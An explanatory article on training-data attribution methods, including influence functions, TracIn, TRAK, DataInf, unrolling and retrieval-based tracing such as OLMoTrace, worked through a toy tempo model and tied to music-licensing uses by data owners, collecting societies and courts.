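# Training-data attribution: what its methods have in common and how far data owners, creators and regulators can trust the scores

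## What does an attribution score say, and who wants to rely on it?

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each example in a machine-learning model's training data contributed to something the model does, such as a chatbot's answer or a music generator's tune. They give each example a number, called an attribution score. One underlying tool, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Engineers first wanted the scores to find mislabelled data and explain odd predictions. Since generative models arrived, people whose work ends up in training sets have begun to want them too.

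*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) organizes the field around three questions. "What to attribute?" refers to the model behavior being explained, such as the loss on one test item, the probability of one generated sentence, or the accuracy over a whole test set. "Attribute to what?" refers to the unit that receives the score, which is usually a single training example but can be as small as a word fragment or as large as an entire dataset. "How to attribute?" refers to the calculation that links the two. A reader needs the answers to all three to understand what a score means.

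In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Stable Audio Open, an openly available audio generator, on 22 artists' catalogues of Creative Commons music. They then studied 200 clips that the resulting model generated. They attribute the model's loss on a clip to an artist's whole catalogue, since each catalogue corresponds to one person or firm to pay.

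### Training, and what one example changes

A model of this kind is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training adjusts them so as to reduce a loss, a measure of error on the training examples. If ℓ(z; θ) stands for the loss on example z when the parameters are θ, training looks for the θ that makes the average over all n examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

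Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each guided by a gradient. A gradient is the direction and rate at which a quantity changes as the parameters change.

A model with a single parameter is enough to illustrate the quantities involved. Suppose it guesses the same tempo, θ, for every song and is trained on three songs at 100, 120 and 140 beats per minute. Let the loss on each song be half the squared difference between the guess and the true tempo. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 120. At that point the gradient of the loss on the 140-beat song is 120 − 140 = −20, so raising the guess slightly would reduce the loss on that song by about 20 times the increase. The gradient is +20 for the 100-beat song and zero for the 120-beat song, so the three gradients cancel and training stops.

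How far the parameters would move if one of those pulls disappeared depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The more steeply the loss curves, the less the parameters shift before the pulls from the other examples balance again. In the tempo model the Hessian is the single number 1. For a model with a billion parameters it has a billion rows and a billion columns, which is why much of the difficulty in applying attribution methods to large models arises.

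The query is the input or output that someone wants to trace back to the training data, such as a generated clip. The behaviour is the quantity measured on that query, which must be a number. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that this number is often a stand-in for what the person wants to know. For example, a singer may want to know why a clip sounds like her, but the method uses the model's loss on the clip.

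A song's leave-one-out effect is the change in the model's behaviour when it is retrained without that song. In the tempo model, where the behaviour is the guess itself, removing the 140-beat song lowers the guess from 120 to 110, an effect of −10. Removing the 100-beat song raises it to 130, an effect of +10. Removing the middle song changes nothing.

An attribution score has the opposite sign, because it credits an example for being there:

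score = behaviour with the example − behaviour without it

The 140-beat song therefore scores +10, the 100-beat song −10 and the middle song 0. A score is positive when the example's presence raises the behaviour, and a larger absolute value means a stronger effect. Deng and colleagues interpret sign and size the same way, but not all published formulas follow this convention. The survey's own derivation of the influence function gives the change on removal. Li and colleagues call influence positive when the change made to the data raises the behaviour, so if that change is a removal, an example that supports an output gets a negative score. In both cases, the sign has to be reversed before the numbers can be compared with scores as defined above.

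The sign of a score can also be confusing when the behaviour is a loss, because a lower loss is better. For example, the tempo model's loss on a new song at 140 beats is ½ × 20² = 200 with all three training songs and ½ × 30² = 450 without the 140-beat training song. That training song's score is therefore 200 − 450 = −250, which means that including it lowers the loss and so helps the model. An artist whose song has a negative score needs to know whether the behaviour was a loss or a probability before she can interpret it.

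The scores of single examples also don't add up to the score of the group. Adding a second 140-beat song to the training set raises the guess to 125. Removing either of the two songs lowers it to 120, so each scores 5, but removing both lowers it to 110, so the pair scores 15. When an artist's songs resemble one another, each can partly substitute for the others, and the song-by-song scores will add up to less than the catalogue's score. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem within a catalogue by removing all of its songs together.

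### Attribution, valuation, provenance and citation

Attribution in this sense is a claim that the model would have treated this clip differently if the artist's catalogue had been missing from training. The term is also often used for resemblance. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that shows users of a music generator the training songs most similar to their output, and they call this training data attribution. Crediting the most similar examples, whether in wording or in an embedding (a list of numbers by which a model represents content), is called retrieval-based attribution. Similarity is useful evidence, especially of copying. But many tracks may share a rhythm or a chord sequence, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* that resemblance cannot by itself establish how a particular training work influenced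 an output.

Deng and colleagues define data valuation as assigning a value to each data point according to its contribution to some measure of usefulness, such as accuracy. They distinguish it from compensation, which turns values into rewards. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead treat data valuation as another name for data attribution. In the music case, attribution and value can easily differ. A string quartet's recordings might dominate the clips in which a user asks for strings and still add little to the generator's revenue, because few users ask for strings. Getting from effects on single outputs to a value for the whole catalogue requires a rule for adding up the effects and sharing out the total. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, a participant's average contribution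 over all orders of joining. The result is still not a price, because prices also depend on demand, on what buyers can pay and on where the revenue comes from.

Provenance is the record of what went into the training set. Developers could settle it by publishing a list, but few do. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), a minority of music systems document the sources and licences of their training data. Its example of good practice is the statement for the generator MusicGen, which names the sources of about 20,000 hours of licensed music. A recording must have been in the training set to have a leave-one-out effect, but being there does not guarantee one. For example, removing the 120-beat song from the tempo model's training set did not change the guess.

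Citation is the most familiar of the four to anyone who has used a chatbot with web search. The system fetches documents when it answers and lists them beside the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports what the output states, and contributive if it is a training source that influenced the model to produce that output. The paper's running example is a question about the moon's diameter, with the answer 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page that gives this figure corroborates the answer whichever model produced it, and whether or not the page was in the training data. A correct citation therefore doesn't explain why the model answered as it did. Conversely, attribution methods may flag training texts whose content has nothing to do with the answer.

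Fetched material does affect an output, though not through training. Some music generators similarly work from a reference recording supplied by the user or the platform. Kim and colleagues, most of them at the company Neutune, built such a system, which logs every recording that goes into a generation. They then swapped logged recordings to test whether they affected the output. When they replaced the recording meant to set the timbre, the output's similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89 on their measure, and its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64. This kind of test takes one more run of a finished model, whereas testing a training example the same way requires training a new model. The log doesn't include material that the generator reproduces from training without having received it as an input, so the team also searched the training data for matches and found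 rare cases.

### Who wants a score, and for what

A data owner, such as a record label negotiating over its catalogue, wants a price. Zhang and colleagues observe that licences for music training data, where they exist, tend to carry flat fees for a catalogue or genre. These fees ignore which data contribute more, and they do not grow in proportion to the revenue from generated music. A label with a distinctive catalogue would like a score to use in negotiations, but it would struggle to get one. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes data providers as external attributors, who want to know the relative importance of their data in the full training set but depend largely on what the developer discloses about the model.

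Creators want credit or payment, and their collecting societies support them. SOCAN (2026), which represents songwriters, composers and publishers in Canada, announced a collaboration with the company Musical AI on the principle that creators must receive both credit and payment when their work influences an AI-generated output. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* explains to members that without attribution they cannot reliably prove that an output used their work, and so cannot collect payment. According to the article, the project has yet to find out how accurate the technology is.

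Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that the Swedish society STIM had licensed the start-up Songfox on behalf of 100,000 artists, with a third-party technology, Sureel, tracing outputs back to human-made works so that the artists can earn from them. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* states that each output can be traced to the works that influenced it, which makes revenues auditable in real time. STIM itself is more cautious. It calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and keeps another way of sharing the money for cases in which attribution gives no reliable basis. This caution is sensible, because a list of influences needs only the right names at the top, while royalties proportional to the scores also require the sizes of the scores to be right.

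Courts and regulators want evidence, often of something other than attribution. The German society GEMA sued Suno, an American music generator, and the law firm CMS reports that the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. The judgment is not yet final. According to GEMA's own account, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, Suno had admitted before the lawsuit that it trained on the songs. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* reports that GEMA also entered simple prompts naming only a song's title, lyrics and musical style, repeated each between 4 and 176 times, and documented the outputs closest to the originals. The court concluded from the comparison that the model had memorised the works.

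According to these accounts, GEMA won by showing provenance and resemblance. Rules that require developers to disclose their training data also call for provenance. A score would matter more if a claimant said her catalogue had shaped an output that didn't sound like any particular song. The judge would have no resemblance to listen for and would have to depend on the score.

### Why nobody simply retrains the model

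Zhang and colleagues measured the leave-one-out effect directly, by following its definition. They trained one model on all 22 catalogues and 22 more models, each with one catalogue missing. The same models serve for every clip, so the number of models needed grows with the number of catalogues, not the number of outputs to be explained. But 22 is a small number, and they were adapting an existing generator, not training one from scratch. A platform that wanted a score for each of a million songs would need a million further models, and would have to train them all again for the next version of its generator. An exact Shapley value requires measuring every possible combination of catalogues, which would take 2²² models, or more than four million, for the 22 artists alone.

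Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so a small leave-one-out effect may be lost in the variation between runs. To separate the two, one has to repeat the training and average the results. Li and colleagues call references based on retraining often prohibitively expensive for large language models, and Kim and colleagues describe retraining as rarely feasible at scale in music. In practice, then, a score for a large model is nearly always an estimate computed without retraining. Influence functions compute the estimate from gradients and the Hessian, gradient similarity uses gradients alone, and retrieval uses how similar the query is to the training examples.

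## How do gradient-based methods estimate the effect of a training example?

Retraining a model without a song cuts the song's weight in the training loss from one to zero. Influence functions estimate how the trained model would respond if that weight changed slightly, using only calculus on the finished model. They then scale up that response to estimate the effect of removing the song entirely.

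### Deriving the influence function

The derivation, as Deng and colleagues set it out, adds a small extra weight ε to one training example z, so that training now minimises

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ)

When ε is zero, this is the ordinary training loss. When ε is −1/n, it cancels the example's share of the average and so removes the example. Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise the new loss, and ∇ for a gradient with respect to the parameters. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

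∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side stays at zero as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the Hessian, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's gradient into a parameter change that is larger in directions where the loss is flatter.

The last step is the chain rule. If the parameters move a little, the behaviour B on the query q changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the movement (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Inserting ε = −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing the example, and reversing the sign turns that effect into a score:

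score(z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇B(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

In the three-song tempo model, the guess has a gradient of 1, the Hessian is 1 and the 140-beat song's gradient is −20. The estimated score is therefore 20/3, or about 6.7, which has the right sign but is a third smaller than the 10 found by retraining.

### From a small change to a full removal

The estimate is too small because it removes the 140-beat song's upward pull on the guess but leaves the song's curvature in the Hessian, which limits how far the guess moves. A better estimate takes one step of Newton's method using only the remaining examples. The step fits a parabola to the loss at the current parameters and jumps to its lowest point. *Newfluence* (2025) estimates leave-one-out effects in this way. The step is exact for the tempo model because its loss is already a parabola. The two remaining songs have an average gradient of (20 + 0)/2 = 10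 and a Hessian of 1, so the guess falls by 10.

Computing a new Hessian for every example would take a lot of computation, but linear regression has a shortcut. The leverage h of a training example is how much the model's prediction for that example moves when the example's target moves by one unit. Raising the 140-beat song to 143 beats would raise the mean by 1, so its leverage is 1/3. Dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h gives the effect of a full removal, so 6.7 divided by 2/3 gives 10. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, trace this correction to a 1982 book by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives the same correction for an example's effect on its own loss, where h in the influence estimate becomes h/(1 − h) in the Newton estimate.

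For most examples in a large dataset, the correction hardly matters. *TICDA* (2026), a paper on models that predict from tables of data, points out that the average leverage in its regression setting is below the number of features divided by the number of examples. But a neural network may have more parameters than examples, and even in a simple model, an example can have very high leverage.

Suppose the tempo model has a second parameter that it uses only for waltzes. The parameter starts at 120, and the training set contains a single waltz, at 180 beats. Training moves the waltz guess to 180, where the loss on the waltz and its gradient are both zero, so the waltz's influence score is also zero. But retraining the model without the waltz would leave the guess at 120. The leverage correction can't fix this, because the waltz has a leverage of 1 and the corrected formula divides zero by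 zero.

Geertsema and Geertsema show why this happens. For common losses, an example's influence on a prediction equals the prediction's sensitivity to the example's target multiplied by the example's residual, which is the gap between that target and the model's output for the example. An example that the model fits perfectly has a residual of zero, so it gets no credit however much the model depends on it. Deng and colleagues report the related objection that influence functions rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. This is a serious weakness for crediting works that a model has memorised.

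Removing a whole catalogue makes the shortfall larger. In the four-song version of the tempo model, with two songs at 140 beats, the pair's true score is 15, but the plain influence scores add up to 7.5. Correcting each song for its own leverage raises the total to 10, which is still too low because removing both songs takes away more curvature than either correction accounts for. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) studies these corrected sums, called rescaled influence functions. It shows that they are almost as accurate as a Newton step for the whole group, even when an adversary chooses which examples to drop. It also proposes a second rescaling, which divides by the fraction of examples that remain.

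### What neural networks break, and what the repairs change

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, so that it has a single minimum, that training reached this minimum, and that the change in weight is small enough for a straight-line approximation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, observe that neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions, because their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and developers rarely train them to convergence. The curvature is zero in a flat direction, so it has no inverse. The inverse is negative in a downward-curving direction, so the formula moves the parameters the wrong way.

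Practitioners modify the Hessian H in two ways to make inverting it more reliable. The first, damping, adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse would multiply a pull by 1,000 without damping, but by only about 10 with λ = 0.1. The other modification replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The curvature of a network's loss comes from both how the loss curves as the network's output changes and how the output curves as the parameters change. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first source, which is never negative for the usual losses, so with damping added the matrix always has an inverse.

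These repairs make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts again from the initial parameters, while the formula describes a change around the trained ones. A network can have many minima, so the two need not end in the same place.
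- Damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. Much of the change that retraining produces can then come from fitting the other data better.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software finds the inverse only approximately.

The researchers measured each part of the gap on small networks that predicted numbers, reconstructed or classified images, or modelled language. The straight-line and software errors were small, and most of the gap came from the fresh start, the damping and the unfinished training.

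Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions in neural networks estimate a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one starts with the trained model and raises the loss on one example, while penalising changes in the model's predictions on the training data and in its parameters. They then deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared the influence estimates with three references. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss.

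| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, correlations of around 0.4 can easily arise by chance, so most of the correlations with retraining are hard to distinguish from zero. The correlations with the PBRF are far too strong to be chance, although the rank correlations are weaker, ranging from 0.52 to 0.99. The influence estimates matched retraining well for regularised logistic regression, which does satisfy the assumptions.

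The paper concludes that influence functions are not "fragile", as earlier critics had said, and that the PBRF is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. That is reasonable for debugging, but a songwriter wants to know what the model would be like if it had never trained on her song, and a model whose other predictions are kept nearly fixed is a poor substitute. The distinction also applies to large systems, since *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target and computed its scores with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

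### Making the calculation affordable

Inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes on the order of p³ operations. Practical methods avoid building the Hessian, since the score needs only the product of its inverse with a gradient. Koh and Liang used iterative procedures that approximate this product in many steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. One of these, LiSSA, has to start again for every query, which makes it slow for explaining thousands of outputs.

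EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the matrix instead. It treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs still has a million weights, so its part of the matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC represents this part by two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, which reduces a trillion numbers to two million. This assumes that inputs and gradients vary independently, which is not strictly true. The "eigenvalue correction" then readjusts the curvature along the main directions. Deng and colleagues call the corrected version provably the better approximation of the curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that it did not clearly improve attribution in their experiments and used the uncorrected version.

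The damped Gauss-Newton matrix can be written as an average of matrices, one for each training example. The correct procedure is to invert this average, but DataInf inverts each example's matrix separately and then averages the inverses. This takes much less computation, because a matrix built from a single gradient has an inverse that can be written down directly using only inner products. The two procedures generally give different results. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, whereas the inverses of 1 and 3 average 0.67. The error shrinks as damping grows. Adding 10 to both numbers gives 0.083 by the correct procedure and 0.084 by DataInf's. However, heavy damping also makes the curvature matter less, so DataInf may then differ little from a method that ignores curvature.

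TRAK starts from the Newton step. Its behaviour is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. It treats this quantity as a linear function of the parameters, which leads to the Gauss-Newton form of the Hessian. It then shrinks each gradient by multiplying it with a random matrix, typically to a few tens of thousands of numbers, so that the remaining matrix is small enough to invert directly. If φ stands for a shrunken gradient of the log-odds and Φ for the table of all of them, the score of training example i is

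φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The factor 1 − pᵢ is the residual again, so an example that the model predicts with near certainty scores close to zero. The full derivation also divides by one minus the leverage, but TRAK drops that term because it had little effect in the paper's experiments. TRAK also averages over several models trained on the same task to reduce the noise from individual training runs.

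Once the curvature is manageable, the main burden is computing and storing a gradient for every training example. Deng and colleagues recommend computing the gradients once, compressing them and keeping them on disk, so that each new query needs only inner products. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stores 64 numbers per layer for each document, instead of the 1,024 in the uncompressed projection. It uses a technique from LoRIF, a method that scaled gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters. But each shortcut adds another approximation, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the final scores still estimate a leave-one-out effect.

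### One training step, and the whole training run

Gradient similarity avoids the Hessian entirely. Suppose the model takes one more training step on example z alone, with step size η. The parameters move by −η∇ℓ(z), and the behaviour changes by approximately

−η ∇B(q)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z)

This is the gradient similarity score. In the tempo model, a step of size 0.1 on the 140-beat song raises the guess by 2 beats. When the behaviour is the loss on the query, many papers leave out the minus sign, so a positive score means the example reduces the loss. Li and colleagues give a single formula that covers this score, the influence function and retrieval by similarity.

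With a single parameter, the influence function and gradient similarity always rank the songs in the same order, because the Hessian rescales every score by the same number. In the waltz version, three songs hold the ordinary guess in place and only one holds the waltz guess, so the waltz parameter has a third of the curvature. The influence function therefore magnifies a pull on the waltz guess three times as much as a pull on the ordinary guess, while gradient similarity weights both pulls equally. *Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

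A single step at the end of training gives little information about what happened earlier. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the query's loss through training. In its ideal form, TracIn credits an example with the whole fall in the query's loss at each step that used it, so the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in that loss over training.

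Measuring every step would mean knowing the query before training began, so Pruthi and colleagues made two approximations. They replaced the actual change at each step with the inner product of the two gradients, and they replaced the thousands of steps with a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(q; θₜ), summed over the checkpoints t

Here a positive number means the example lowered the query's loss. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the inner products had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at each step. The choice of checkpoints mattered more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training came closer to the step-by-step sum than the last checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

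TracIn works for the waltz example. Each early training step on the waltz raises the model's guess for it, and when that guess is the behaviour being measured, the steps add up to the full 60 beats. Pruthi and colleagues add that TracIn credits both copies of a duplicated example, although deleting only one of them may change nothing.

TracIn can also count effects that did not last. Suppose an early step on the 140-beat song raises the guess by 2 beats. Later steps on the whole training set pull the guess back towards the mean, and with a step size of 0.1, each removes a tenth of the remaining difference. After 20 such steps, only about a quarter of a beat remains, but the TracIn score still includes the full 2 beats.

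Unrolling corrects for this by following each change through the rest of the training run. Every step after the change multiplies it by I − ηH, using the Hessian and step size at that step. The final effect of an example is the sum of what remains of the changes from all the steps that used it. The calculation doesn't require convexity or convergence, and it can account for the optimiser, the changing step size and the point at which the example appeared. However, unrolling still misses the waltz's effect, because it measures the response to a small change in weight, and with slightly less weight the waltz would still have brought the guess to 180, given enough steps.

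Memory limits exact unrolling in practice, because the method needs the model's parameters at every training step. By 2024, the largest model it had been applied to had about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. In their experiments it used six checkpoints and took roughly six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. SOURCE can also separate stages of training, whereas an influence function treats the final parameters as optimal for the data from every stage at once. This matters for a music generator that a company first trains on a general collection and later adapts to licensed catalogues. Sindlinger and colleagues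 nevertheless left unrolling methods out of their November 2026 comparison, because these methods scale poorly to many queries.

SOURCE also provides a new explanation of damping. With a single segment of K steps of size η, its formula is close to a damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK). For 100 steps of size 0.1, λ is 0.1. In steep directions, training has time to converge, so the response is the usual inverse of the curvature. In flat directions, the number of steps limits how far the parameters move, and damping limits the response in much the same way.

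### When only the final model is available

Unrolling and TracIn need records that outsiders rarely have. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts attribution problems by what the investigator can access. An investigator who has the training algorithm can retrain the model on altered data and measure what an example contributed. One who has checkpoints and details such as the step sizes can trace an example through the actual training run. Someone who downloads an open model from a site such as Hugging Face usually has only the final model and can do neither.

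All three levels assume that the investigator also has the training data. A record label that downloaded a model without the training data could compute the gradient similarity between its own songs and a clip, but it couldn't compute a Hessian over the rest of the training set.

Wei and colleagues argue that one cannot tell from a final model what an example contributed, because one cannot go back and change the training. They say one can instead measure how sensitive the model is to the example now, and they propose further training as the reference for this sensitivity. The investigator continues training from the final parameters twice, once on all the data and once without example z, and compares how the two resulting models behave. Subtracting one model's results from the other's removes the changes that would have happened anyway because the original model had not converged. Repeating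 both runs with the data in different random orders and averaging the results removes most of the noise.

They then show that the familiar gradient methods approximate this procedure. Let Δ be the movement of the parameters during further training, and let R be the sum of the losses on the data used. If the movement is small, further training approximately minimises

∇Rᵀ Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ + (λ/2) ‖Δ‖²

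where the last term keeps the movement small. Dropping the middle term gives a first-order approximation, whose solution is Δ = −∇R/λ. Leaving out z changes ∇R to ∇R − ∇ℓ(z), so the two solutions differ by ∇ℓ(z)/λ. The inner product with the behaviour's gradient is then

(1/λ) ∇B(q)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z)

Apart from the sign, which is that of leaving the example out, this is gradient similarity with 1/λ as the step size.

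Keeping the middle term gives a second-order approximation. Differentiating its solution with respect to the weight of z, as in the derivation of the influence function, gives a difference of

(H + λI)⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z) + ∇²ℓ(z) Δ]

where ∇²ℓ(z) is the example's own matrix of second derivatives and Δ is now the movement on the full data. If the model has converged, Δ is zero and what remains is the damped influence function. Existing methods drop the extra term even when the model has not converged. Replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix and adding each method's own shortcuts leads to EK-FAC, DataInf and the single-model version of TRAK. The derivation needs neither convexity nor convergence, only a small amount of further training.

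To find out how good these approximations are, Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets. Four were tables, two for predicting numbers (the strength of concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings) and two for predicting classes (credit risk and income). The other two were CIFAR-10, which contains small images, and SST-2, which contains sentences labelled by sentiment. They used small networks for the tables, a nine-layer image network for CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT for SST-2. They left out 100 training examples one at a time for each table and 50 for CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and averaged over 100 random seeds. For BERT alone, this took about 1,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

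They compared each method's scores with those from further training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. First-order methods were closest to the reference at first but lost accuracy as further training went on. The influence functions computed by iterative procedures held steady or improved, but they never came as close to the reference as the first-order methods had at their best. On the income data, one of them eventually overtook the first-order methods, but only after those had declined. DataInf behaved like a first-order method, and its scores usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with gradient similarity, so its treatment of curvature made little difference. TRAK did badly, but it was run with only one model, and its published results depend on averaging across models.

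All the methods did worse on images and text. For SST-2, almost every left-out sentence had an effect close to zero, and the same two sentences were the most influential for nearly all the queries. Gradient methods did not reproduce this lopsided pattern well. Averaging over more seeds brought the reference closer to the gradient scores on every dataset, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

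These results are less favourable to influence functions than those of Bae and colleagues in 2022, largely because they use a different reference. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses an unusual training objective, chosen to be close to influence functions. Further training is a more demanding and more meaningful test because developers do it to real models. But as with the waltz, a model that has fitted an example perfectly may not change when further training leaves that example out, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure in such cases.

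Sensitivity also can't be used as a measure of contribution. On the concrete and energy data, Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found them nearly uncorrelated. Someone who has only the final model can use these methods to estimate how it would react to a little more training without a song, but should not present the result as how much the song contributed to the model.

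## What do gradient-based methods and retrieval have in common?

An investigator can compute gradients with only the final model, but retrieval-based attribution often needs no access to the model. It looks for similarity in individual words, exact stretches of text or embeddings. None of these comparisons uses a training loss, so it is not obvious that retrieval measures influence, but Li and colleagues derive embedding similarity and the main gradient-based scores from the same formula.

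### How retrieval assigns credit

BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a training document by the query words it contains. If word t occurs f times in document d, then

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b|d|/avg)), summed over the words t in the query

The weight idf(t) is larger for words that few documents contain, |d|/avg is the document's length relative to the average, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. In a document of average length, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once and 1.96 for a word that occurs ten times, so repetition soon adds little to the score. BM25 doesn't use word order or the model that produced the answer, so if two models gave the same answer to the same question, it would credit the same documents for both.

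Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that looks for exact copies. It covers the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their full training data. For the largest of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The system handles each response in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data, does not run past the end of a sentence or line, and is not part of a longer match.
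2. It keeps the stretches with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the whole prompt and response as the query.

The system can search so much text because it keeps an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The longest match for any stretch of the response is then next to where that stretch would fall in the index. Steps 1 to 3 take about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length. A human expert gave an earlier version's top-ranked documents an average relevance rating of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the expert was judging whether a document was on topic, not whether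 it had affected the response. The third step would also cause problems if anyone paid creators based on these lists, because if a phrase occurred in 5,000 documents, only ten of them, chosen at random, would get credit.

Exact matching also works poorly when an output reuses its source with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure that reaches 100% when the true source always comes first. Each renamed identifier splits a long match into short pieces that many documents share. An exact search for a melody's notes would also fail if the melody were moved to another key.

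Embeddings allow looser matches. An encoder turns each text, image or recording z into a list of numbers φ(z), and the score is an inner product:

score(z) = φ(q)ᵀ φ(z)

The numbers can come from the model under study, which computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studies one method that compares the final-layer hidden states of the last token, and another that averages the hidden states over all tokens. It also studies two separate embedding models built for search. Like BM25 scores, scores from a separate embedding model are limited because they don't depend on which model produced the output.

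Most encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, not to predict which texts affect a model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained an encoder called AirRep to predict these effects. They fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples, and measured each resulting model's loss on held-out queries. They then adjusted an existing encoder to give higher scores for a query to the subsets that had produced a lower loss on it. They ignored pairs of subsets with almost the same loss, since the difference might have been noise.

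On four datasets that AirRep had not seen, its predictions of the effects of training subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the actual effects. The encoder scored 0.08 before this training, and the best gradient-based method scored 0.18. The test used the same small language model that had supplied AirRep's training signal, which probably helped AirRep. Even so, the improvement from 0.08 to 0.26 shows that an ordinary embedding leaves out much of the information about influence.

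### A formula that covers both

An influence score has no definite value until someone has chosen what to measure and what to change. Li and colleagues combine the behaviour B with two further choices, and call the three together a specification. The intervention P is the change made to the data or the training objective on account of one example. The training process T turns that change into an altered model. If θ stands for the parameters of the actual model and θ′ for those of the altered one, the influence of the example is the average, over any randomness in training, of

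B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)

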